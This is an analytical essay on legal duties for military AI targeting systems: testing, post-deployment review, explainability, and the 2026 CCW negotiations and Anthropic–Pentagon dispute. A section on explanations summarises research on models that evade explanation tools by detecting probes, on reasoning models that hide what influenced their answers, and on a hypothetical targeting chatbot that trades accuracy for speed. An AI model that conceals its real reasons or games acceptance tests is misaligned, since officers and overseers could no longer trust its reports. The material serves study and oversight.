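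It is hard to find out how the review works in practice. According to a 2019 congressional report cited by Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through it by then. Officials have since avoided discussing particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The outlet still found the Pentagon "largely unforthcoming" in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

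The directive is also changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared, so a newer version may since have replaced the 2023 provisions described here. The memorandum also ordered standardised testing methods within 120 days, which could make results easier to compare. But it calls on agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official under time pressure could easily treat a 3,000-case test as such a barrier. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the Pentagon could properly analyse the risks to American troops within 90 days.

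A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would write the review into law and specify testing criteria (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses usually outnumber accidents, so engineers can learn from them before anyone dies. The bill would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to make sure the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

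Britain's detailed guidance on military AI is mostly about ethics. Its main rulebook for dependable military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, sets out requirements under five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and only three on law in the rulebook's section on legal and ethical matters. The passages on assurance, the process of showing that a system is fit for use, don't mention law.

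Britain does conduct legal reviews, under separate rules, but companies develop much of the technology first. IHL doesn't oblige them to make lawful products, and the ministry hasn't told them in any detail what the law will require. Sari and Evans fear that the ministry will end up with finished systems that it must either redesign at great expense or use at the risk of breaking the law. Britain is spending more than £1 billion on a Digital Targeting Web that links sensors to weapons for faster decisions, so finding a legal problem late could be very expensive. If the ministry asked in the contract for error rates under different conditions, a supplier could collect the data while the design was still cheap to change.

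### Learning from mistakes after deployment

Assaad and Dorsey argue that a single review before deployment isn't enough for software that changes afterwards. They draw on an engineering framework in which risk assessment and testing continue throughout a system's life. Kwik proposes "iterative assessment", in which an army applies what it learns from using a system to both the legal review and the next attack.

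He builds it around two invented cases. In the case of the drones and the clothing pattern, several platoons kill civilians over a month before anyone sees the connection. In the other, a chatbot helps officers analyse targets. Under pressure, the officers phrase their questions urgently, and the chatbot responds by favouring speed over accuracy. After a month, a charity reports that many of the approved targets were civilians.

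In both cases, people learned something new about a system that hadn't changed. Most rules on repeating a review wouldn't apply, because only a change in the system or its use triggers them. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires a new senior review when the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Belgium's rule on new information looks broad enough to cover such a discovery. Kwik wants every legal approval to be provisional and open to revision as data come in, as is already common for commercial software and drug certification. Reviewers might then bar the drones from regions where people wear such patterns, and withdraw approval of the chatbot.

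A review of that kind would probably take longer than a month, so Kwik says that in the meantime commanders should monitor what happens to civilians after each strike, share reports with other units and their superiors, and act on any pattern. Sharing is essential because one unit rarely has enough data. If each of five platoons has a 10% chance of making one such mistake in a month, a platoon that makes one has little reason for alarm. But if the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five platoons make one in the same month is one in 100,000, so a headquarters that received all five reports should suspect a common cause. Commanders whose own drones have made no mistakes also have to respond, because all the drones run the same software.

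The reports will show that the victims were local civilians, but not the camera angle. Kwik would therefore accept a commander grounding the drones, flying them only where extra surveillance finds no local civilians, or using them only for defence in places without such civilians. He would not accept her guessing that clothing is to blame and checking only for distinctive clothes. Her guess would be partly right, but she has no evidence for it yet, and civilians would die if she were wrong.

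Kwik assumes that everyone in both cases had already met their legal duties, and treats the first deaths as accidents. That seems right for the drones, but it is too generous to the officers who used the chatbot. The reported check of Lavender took about two weeks at most, and checking a similar sample of the chatbot's recommendations could have exposed the problem well before the charity did. If such a check was feasible for the army, the later deaths look more like a failure to verify targets than like accidents.

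He acknowledges the limits of his proposal. He presents it as best practice rather than existing law, because Article 36 refers only to the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a weapon, not to the period afterwards. Monitoring is expensive, and drones and analysts investigating past strikes are unavailable for other work. NATO's targeting procedure already ends with an assessment, but armies mostly use this step to check whether they hit the target and need to strike again. An army that keeps poor records of civilian harm could follow the whole procedure and learn very little from it.

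Existing law may already require more of the proposal than Kwik claims. Once a commander has the reports, the duty to take feasible precautions applies to her next attack, and Kwik agrees that ignoring the reports would be unreasonable. It is an open question whether she must seek out such reports, though the duty of constant care gives some support for requiring it.

### Secrecy, delay and constant updates

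An army has good reason to keep its software's error profile secret, but this doesn't justify all the secrecy that armies practise. Enemies who learned that the software fails at dusk would move at dusk, and those who knew which images confuse it could try to produce them. Without revealing any technical weakness, the Pentagon could disclose how many weapons have gone through senior review, how many the reviewers rejected and how many received waivers. Human Rights Watch has called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. Inspectors with security clearance could read the detailed test reports and publish only whether the army met its own standard.

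Delay is a more serious objection when soldiers or civilians are under attack. Suppose analysts need ten minutes to establish that one person in a test sample is a civilian. A sample of 3,000 people takes 500 hours, or five ten-hour days for ten analysts. That is a small part of a month-long operation, but too long for a base that expects an assault tonight. The army can shorten the wait by testing the system under likely conditions in advance, or by starting with a narrow use that needs less evidence, such as nominating only vehicles outside the town. An emergency waiver is reasonable if it expires after a few days, because commanders with an open-ended waiver will have little reason to finish the test.

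Self-assessment is harder to fix. The army that wants a system usually pays for the tests, chooses the conditions and decides whether the result is good enough. The officials who approve weapons under Directive 3000.09 all belong to the department that will use them. They are senior enough to overrule an enthusiastic project manager, but they also answer for the department's success in war. An independent test office provides some protection if it has enough staff to run its own trials. As a further safeguard, assessors can record the expected number of wrongful strikes before deployment. If the army expected 10 and investigators later confirm 60, it will struggle to claim that nothing went wrong.

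Strictly speaking, each new version of the software needs its own 3,000 trials, so a supplier that issues an update every week would never finish testing. Testers can save a lot of work by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases and examining only those where the results differ. If the versions disagree about 40 people out of 100,000, an analyst can check all 40 in a day. But engineers who see the stored cases too often will start tuning the software to them, so testers have to keep some cases hidden and regularly add new ones from the field.

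The directive similarly requires tests of each change to confirm that critical safety features still work, with automated tools wherever feasible, but it requires a new senior review only for substantial changes. A series of small updates could therefore add up to a very different system without triggering that review. To prevent this, the army can compare each update with the version that officials last approved, as well as with the previous version.

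Sometimes an update corrects a dangerous error, and people could die if the old version stays in use during testing. If engineers have a fix for software that confuses long tools with rifles at dusk, the commander can stop using the software at dusk until testers have checked the fix, rather than rely on either the old version or an untested one.

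## Whether a system must be able to explain its output

After thousands of test cases, an army may know quite accurately how often its software is wrong but not know why the software picked a particular man. The officer who reviews the man's file sees a name, an address and perhaps a score. Whether the law also entitles the officer to an explanation depends partly on what kind of explanation it would be.

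### Four kinds of explanation

| What the army provides | Example | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| A general account of the system | It compares people's phone records with those of known fighters | The commander who decides whether to use it |
| Reasons for one output | This man's phone spent three nights in a house that fighters use | The officer who reviews the nomination |
| Confidence and limits | A score of 90 has been right nine times in ten, but nobody has tested the system at dusk | The commander, and the operator of an autonomous weapon |
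| Records | The software version, threshold, input data and human decisions | The investigator, and the engineer who has to fix the fault |

A sailor with ten seconds for each incoming missile doesn't have time to read the system's explanation for its output. He needs to learn beforehand what the system confuses with a missile, so that he knows when to switch it off. An officer with hours to consider a named man as a target does have time to read an explanation.

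A confidence score gives the officer nothing to check, even though it can look like a reason. It also has to be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the people who score 90 are targets. Testers can measure calibration and should do so separately for each group.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Some models, such as a short list of rules or a points table, are simple enough for anyone to work through by hand, so they need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use such models for serious decisions. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use and whose workings are secret.

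Rudin's argument applies best to data that already come in meaningful columns, such as a person's contacts or changes of phone. Software like Lavender reportedly relies on data of this kind, so a readable model might do the job about as well. It would also let a lawyer see that the army was treating a new phone as a sign of membership in an armed group. (An enemy who stole the list of rules would learn just as much.)

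Drone video is harder, because the software that recognises objects in it is usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers that nobody can read as rules. For opaque models like these, engineers compute an explanation after the output:

- A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result.
- A local approximation changes the input slightly many times, records how the score moves, and fits a simple model to the results. The best-known method is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016).
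- A counterfactual gives the smallest change that would have altered the output. For example, the man would have scored below the threshold without the three nights in the fighters' house.
- A language model can write out its reasons in prose.

### When an explanation is plausible but wrong

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can still convince the officer, because he cannot see whether it is faithful.

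In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps meant to show which parts of a picture influenced a network's output. They replaced the numbers inside trained networks with random ones, which destroyed what the networks had learned. Some popular methods still produced almost the same heat maps, so those maps can't have depended much on that learning. Even a faithful map shows only which part of the picture mattered. If the software mistakes a hoe for a rifle, the map will highlight the hoe, much as it would highlight a rifle.

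Local approximations can fail too. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that decided real cases purely by race. It detected the artificial inputs that LIME and a similar method, SHAP, use as probes, and used harmless features to decide those, so the explanations pointed to the harmless features. An army is unlikely to deceive its own officers this way, but a supplier has a motive to do so if it wants to pass an acceptance test.

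Language models produce the most persuasive explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether such explanations faithfully reflect how a model reaches its answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail are poor signs of faithfulness.

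Another Anthropic study from the same year, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, traced how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

Faithfulness also varies between models. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), asked models to compare two things and then reversed the question. Sometimes a model gave the same answer both times, which can't be right, and argued fluently for it each time. They found such rationalisation in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini but only 0.14% for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

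None of these experiments involved targeting, but the same risk could easily arise there. An officer who asks a chatbot to confirm that a man is a fighter might receive a careful, detailed account of the evidence, even though the model gave that answer because of how he worded his request.

Testers can catch some unfaithful explanations by removing the evidence they cite. If the software attributes a man's nomination to his phone data, but his score hardly changes when testers delete that data, the explanation is probably wrong. The score may also hold steady because the phone data and another piece of evidence are each enough on their own, so testers should try deleting both.

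### The argument that the law requires reasons

A commander must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Both rules are hard to apply if the system gives her only a name. She doesn't know which check would help, because the nomination might rest on a phone, an informant or a face in a video, and each calls for a different check. She also can't judge how much doubt remains about this person, as opposed to the average person on the list.

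She may not even be able to tell whether her other evidence is independent. Suppose an informant has told her that the man is a fighter, and the software also nominates him. If the software's data include a report from the same informant, she has only one source, though she appears to have two.

*Algorithmic Fog of War* (2021), by Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers, develops this argument furthest. They observe that armies want automation for complicated tasks in changing surroundings, which pushes designers towards opaque models. People then can't foresee what the system will do or explain what it did. Kwik and van Engers trace both problems through development, before deployment and after it. They conclude that IHL doesn't regulate opaque AI directly, but that fully opaque AI could violate it by preventing key requirements from being met.

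This conclusion is narrower than a duty to explain every output. A commander can foresee the behaviour of a well-tested system fairly well without understanding any single result, and most real systems fall somewhere in between because of the word "fully". A lack of reasons also does not matter when other evidence settles the question. If fresh drone video shows the man launching a rocket, the commander has verified her target regardless of how the software produced its output.

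The argument for requiring an explanation is strongest when the software infers a person's status from patterns and nobody has seen him do anything hostile. His status is then in doubt, and the patterns may be the only evidence of it. An officer who can't find out what the patterns are can check the man's name and address, but not that evidence.

### The argument that testing is enough

Medicine offers a precedent for relying on things nobody can explain. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, though good trials had shown that it did. On this view, a commander who knows her software's error rate under the conditions she faces has the information she needs, and an explanation of how the software works adds little.

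The comparison with aspirin works well for a munition that recognises tanks, but less well for software that recognises fighters, because fighters can change their behaviour to avoid being identified. If they start giving their phones to other people, the trial results no longer apply, and the commander may find out only after the wrong people have been killed. She might suspect the problem sooner if she could see that most of this week's nominations relied on phone data.

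People also can't fully explain their own judgements. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and almost all of them denied that position could have mattered. It seems unfair to require software to have a kind of self-knowledge that soldiers lack.

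But an investigator asks an analyst which report she read, when it was written and whether she knew that the family had moved. He doesn't need her to describe her brain. Investigators can answer the equivalent questions about software if its designers record the inputs. So the comparison with people counts against demanding a complete account of the model's reasoning, but not against demanding the evidence.

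A third objection is that a more explainable model may make more mistakes. *Performance or Explainability?* (Kwik and van Engers, 2023) treats both as legally required and recognises that improving one can reduce the other. Rudin thinks people exaggerate the conflict. She may be right about tabular data, but an army that insisted on an interpretable model for drone video would probably have to accept far more errors.

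The philosopher Nathan Wood makes the most sceptical case in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024). He argues that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so explainability is irrelevant to them, and that most military systems that do contain AI are simple enough to explain easily. In his view, explanations of the few opaque systems mainly help designers and people who diagnose faults, while the soldiers who use a system gain more from learning to work with it well. Explanations may even mislead soldiers, who could assume that an explainable system is less likely to be wrong.

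Wood warns against expecting too much of explainable AI, though he doesn't oppose it, and the research on faithfulness supports his warning well. His argument is persuasive for a missile crew, who need practice far more than reasons for the system's output. His division between designers and users fits less well when the user is an officer deciding whether a man is a fighter, because that officer is diagnosing a possible fault each time the system nominates someone.

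### A system that is wrong 2% of the time

Suppose an army's software gives no reasons for its nominations, and the army knows that 2% of them are wrong. Out of 1,000 nominations, about 20 would be wrong.

Both sides of the debate should reach the same conclusion about software that guides munitions against radars. Nobody reads an explanation while the munition is in the air. The commander needs to know where the 2% error rate applies and how to keep the weapon away from places where a mistake would kill civilians, and the engineers need records. With these measures in place, a duty to explain each target selection would give civilians no extra protection.

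If the software nominates people as targets in their homes, a 2% chance of error would probably pass the legal test of reasonable belief, but officers still have to make any feasible check. If the software gives reasons for a nomination, officers can use them to decide where to spend their time checking.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 nominations rest mainly on a phone's location, and 12 of those are wrong, along with eight of the other 800. The officers have 100 hours to review them. If the system gives no reasons, they can spend six minutes on each file. If that catches 30% of the errors, 14 wrong names remain. If the system gives reasons, they can spend half an hour on each phone-based file instead. If that catches 80% of the errors in those files, about ten wrong names remain, even though nobody has reviewed the other 800 files.

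A short label such as "based mainly on phone location" would be enough explanation. The army needs to know which evidence most influenced the output and how often relying on that kind of evidence has led to mistakes, but it doesn't need to understand how the network works.

The calculation changes if software that can explain its output is less accurate. Suppose the only version that gives reasons is wrong 4% of the time, or 40 times in 1,000 nominations. Hurried officers using the opaque version let 14 wrong names through. To let fewer through with the explainable version, they would have to catch more than 65% of its errors, so the explanations would have to more than double their detection rate.

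### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

The best medical evidence suggests that an improvement of that size is unlikely. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time without AI, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When heat maps accompanied the advice, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance. The maps often highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians that the advice was unreliable.

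Some explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues found this effect when people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

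The few experiments with military tasks are more encouraging. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Joseph Mercado, Michael Rupp and colleagues had volunteers direct unmanned vehicles with advice from a software agent. The agent ranked two plans for each mission, but its second choice was sometimes better. Volunteers performed better when the agent also showed its reasoning and the outcomes it expected, and they took no longer to decide.

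Ning Wang, David Pynadath and Susan Hill found something similar in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016). Volunteers searched simulated buildings with a robot that reported whether each one was safe, and the team performed better when the robot explained its reports. In both experiments, the researchers had designed the software to explain itself accurately, but a heat map may not accurately show how a neural network reached its output.

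These results may conflict less than they seem to. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI's help. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. The volunteers could trace a highlighted route to see whether it ran into a wall, but the clinicians had no equally quick way to check a heat map.

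To be useful, a system's reason for nominating a target would have to be one the officer can check. If the reason is "This phone was in this house on these three nights", he can try to find out who was carrying the phone. "Behaviour consistent with membership, 94%" gives him nothing to check and may only reinforce automation bias. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on officers reviewing realistic target files. An army could do so by adding reasons to half of the false files it already uses to measure detection rates.

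Explanations have a better record at exposing a flaw in the whole system. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which the wolves stood in snow, so it learned to look for snow. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted the model after seeing its predictions, but only three did after seeing which parts of the pictures it used. An army that ran the same exercise before deployment might find that its software recognises tanks by the mud around them. This supports Wood's view that designers gain the most from explanations, but civilians also benefit when designers find the fault.

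### What happened to explainability in Geneva

States came close to including explainability in an international text on autonomous weapons in 2026. The CCW group of government experts on these weapons had spent three years working on a set of elements for a possible instrument. The terms predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable had been dropped from the draft by March, when the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for them to be restored. The coalition argued in *Box IV* (2026) that nobody can adequately understand a system's effects unless the system has all four properties.

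Requirements that autonomous weapons operate and function in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way returned in the summer. They appeared in paragraph 39(c) of a draft final report sent out on 7 July, which the UN's disarmament office lists (UNODA, 2026).

The ICRC urged states to keep the paragraph. The draft also prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The ICRC argued that the two provisions together put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. It also considered predictable and reliable functions essential to meaningful human control. These are strong reasons for requiring predictability and reliability, but weaker ones for requiring explainability, since a weapon can behave predictably even if nobody can explain a particular choice.

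Pakistan filled that gap on 2 September, according to the machine-made transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its delegate said that predictability lets people anticipate what a system will do, and reliability means it does so consistently. He said that traceability and explainability make it possible to investigate afterwards and hold individuals accountable. He called the four concepts "the load-bearing connection" between human control and the draft's rules on accountability.

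Russia's delegate said that Russia did not understand exactly what the terms meant or how they would be applied in practice, and could not easily accept them without definitions, though it was willing to help write some. The complaint has some merit, because "explainable" can refer to anything from a user manual to the reasons for a single strike. The term should therefore be defined, and Pakistan had offered a workable start that same morning.

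The United States said it could not accept several of the remaining paragraphs because they misstated IHL or went beyond the scope of the CCW and the group's mandate. The next day its delegate called the outstanding work largely "a technical exercise". He wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle.

According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session on 2 September, Britain's delegate said that none of the terms "predictable, explainable and traceable" had a distinct legal meaning, although engineers and governments used them widely. She proposed dropping "traceable" because it was too close to "explainable", but keeping the requirement that a system's outputs be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use. Australia and Singapore supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently",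 since no system is perfectly predictable. That was a sensible change, and it would also have allowed for the difference between a missile crew that must decide quickly and an officer who has hours.

A delegate from Utrecht University suggested how to keep the substance of the terms if the terms themselves were rejected. The delegate argued that IHL treaties don't list predictability as a separate requirement, but commanders can't take precautions or assess proportionality without it. Other paragraphs already covered much of the substance. Only traceability was missing, so the delegate proposed a sentence directing states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. This would replace the abstract term "traceable" with something an inspector could look for.

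The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revision on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed language in IHL, but he kept them and added clarifications. That afternoon, Chile regretted that explainability no longer ranked equally with the other three terms, according to the United Nations.

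The report that the group adopted by consensus at its 4 September session no longer contained any of the four terms. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions, but it does not say which of them had the terms removed.

The adopted text still uses the word "understood". On 3 September, in den Bosch introduced "can be" before it because it is difficult to ensure that anybody actually understands. At a preparatory meeting later that month, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons in different circumstances "can be understood".

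An army could meet that requirement with a general description of the weapon and its limits, if it is based on good tests. The requirement concerns the weapon's effects, so the army wouldn't have to explain why the weapon selected one vehicle over another. It also applies only to autonomous weapons, so it doesn't help the officer reviewing a list of names, who has the most use for reasons.

Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate put a further limit on record, saying that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. An army can explain a system to its own officers without publishing any of these. But if a company built the system, the army may not have them, and would need a contract requiring the supplier to disclose enough to show what the software was trained on and where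 it is likely to fail.

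## How the three duties could be made binding

The report that states adopted in Geneva in September 2026 is not legally binding. Binding duties could come from a treaty based on it, a court's interpretation of existing rules, a defence ministry's order or a clause in a software contract. These routes bind different people, and they differ even more in whether anyone would notice a breach.

| Route | Whom it binds | How a breach would come to light | What could follow |
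|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the duties into existing IHL | Every state, though some only through customary law | The army's own inquiry, a UN mission or a leak | Reparation and, rarely, prosecution |
| National policy or statute | One state's officials and soldiers | Internal audit, and for a statute also legislators and courts | Discipline or loss of funding |
| Political declaration | Nobody, legally | Other governments or campaigners compare conduct with promises | Criticism |
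| Supplier contract | The army and the company that sign it | Whichever side can see how the army uses the software | Termination or a lawsuit |
| New CCW protocol | The states that join it | As for existing IHL, unless the protocol adds reporting or inspection | Reparation, plus any penalties the protocol requires |

Existing law covers the most armies and needs no negotiation. But it can be applied only to known cases, and the evidence that software nominated the wrong targets is mostly in the attacker's own files. Additional Protocol I provides for a fact-finding commission, but it can investigate only states that have accepted its authority. Military manuals may achieve more. If several governments wrote in their manuals that verifying a target includes knowing how often the software is wrong, lawyers elsewhere could cite this as evidence of what the rule on verifying targets requires.

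A defence ministry can act fastest because it needs no other state's agreement, and it can discipline soldiers who disobey. But it can reverse its own rules just as quickly, as the United States did with its 1% limit for cluster munitions, while a statute is harder to withdraw.

The best-known political declaration is the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023, which more than 50 governments have endorsed. It contains mild versions of all three duties, none of them legally binding. Under the declaration, armies should test systems for well-defined uses, train staff to recognise automation bias, use methods that their own personnel can understand and audit, and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

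A CCW protocol would legally bind its members, but enforcement would probably be weak. The amended protocol on mines requires parties to punish people who break its rules and wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in a conflict, yet no inspectors check compliance. The most encouraging precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before armies had used it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that this protocol had 111 parties by May 2026. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because armies already use them and want more.

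### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic tried to restrict military use by contract. It provided its Claude models for the Pentagon's classified networks on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop the two exclusions.

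In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most advanced AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. His objection amounts to a condition based on error rates, although he did not say what rate he would accept.

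Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the Pentagon had no interest in either use but would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. This objection is serious because nobody elected Anthropic, the company could change its terms in the middle of a war, and a commander shouldn't have to consult a supplier's lawyers before defending a base. But a company that knows its product's weaknesses is well placed to warn against a use, as ordinary manufacturers often do.

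On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, which would restrict military contractors' dealings with it. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another statute while it considered the case. Neither court decided in these interim rulings whether the models were reliable enough for weapons.

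The Pentagon reached an agreement with Anthropic's rival OpenAI. According to the wording OpenAI published, the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or departmental policy requires human control. This restriction depends on the Pentagon's own policy, which it can change.

A supplier can refuse to sell, but an army with several suppliers can go to another one. A supplier may also be unable to see what happens on a classified network, and would then have to learn of a breach from the press. Anthropic's exclusion also didn't cover software that recommends targets to people. Contracts are probably more useful when the army makes the demands. A briefing by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, listed by UNODA, described procurement as the phase in which armies carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines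 will interact. A ministry can refuse to pay until it has the test results.

### The draft of December 2025

The CCW's expert group worked from a "rolling text" that its chair kept revising. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), mixed existing law with recommendations. It generally used "must" and "prohibited" for what states were ready to treat as obligations, and "should" for advice.

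| Subject | What the draft provided | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires | A ban on use | "prohibited" |
| Human judgement and control | Suited to the context, so that use and effects stay lawful | "is needed" |
| Means of control | A responsible chain of command, and limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | "should" |
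| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism, or both | "should" |
| Legal reviews | A review before use, and another after significant modifications | "should" |
| Testing | Tests and realistic simulations, so that staff understand what the weapon can and can't do | "should" |
| Automation bias | Measures to prevent and reduce it "as much as possible" | "should" |
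| Accountability | Individual accountability, and effective mechanisms for investigating incidents | "must" |

The veto, the risk assessment and understandable output were thus mostly recommendations. A timer alone would have satisfied the deactivation clause, even if no person could stop an attack. The testing clause set no maximum error rate, so an army could have tested a weapon, learned that half its targets were wrong, and still followed the advice. The draft also recommended restricting autonomous weapons to "military objects", which would have ruled out using them to target people.

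The draft's use of "should" for legal reviews didn't release any state from Article 36, because the draft presented these measures as additions to states' legal obligations. It also said that designers, developers and users "must" take all the prohibitions and measures on use into account, so a government would have had to consider the recommended measures but could then have rejected them.

### What changed by 4 September 2026

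Much of the last week's argument was about whether to keep the December draft's "human judgement and control" or adopt the chair's proposal, "control and human judgment". In a debate transcribed by the United Nations, Israel said it preferred the chair's wording because the old phrase, read as a single concept, could suggest continuous human control over a weapon, whereas people might exercise judgement through its design, its settings or the decision to activate it. Britain argued that control by people is only one of several kinds of control that a state may need. Panama preferred the old wording and said that human control was necessary for deciding who is legally responsible when a weapon violates IHL.

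The proposal closest to a human veto in that debate was that people should keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy and couldn't work in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The ICRC didn't insist on it. In its view, IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

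Delegates also disagreed about whether the listed measures were compulsory. Canada said they were neither existing obligations nor cumulative. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" turned essential safeguards into options. The ICRC considered all the measures necessary as a minimum, and pointed out that the text set no maximum area or duration. Only the ICRC's reading would give the list much effect, because a state that may choose which measures to apply can leave out any it finds inconvenient and still say it followed the text.

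The December draft had also provided that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. The chair removed this paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. The draft also lost its requirement of explainability and, according to the ICRC's account in 日本時事新聞, its ban on using weapons with unpredictable effects, despite broad support for the ban.

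The requirement for legal review became stronger, at least in form. Hours before the group adopted its report, Turkey's delegate listed the paragraph on reviews among those that used "must", according to the United Nations transcript. But the delegate added that each "must" applied to a state only to the extent of its own obligations, and that Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, did not accept these paragraphs as settled customary law. On that interpretation, the stronger wording creates no new obligation for Turkey.

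The adopted report still requires control and human judgement, and says that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. 日本時事新聞 lists the measures for exercising control: a responsible human chain of command, appropriate limits on scale, targets, duration and area, and the ability to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. The report also calls for measures against automation bias and against bias in data and models. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria told a preparatory meeting later that month that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still called the common understanding "no minor feat", with some justification, because neither Russia nor the United States blocked the report.

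### Two more years

At their Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, the parties to the CCW endorsed the September text. They gave the expert group two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", and avoided the word "negotiate" in the decision. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

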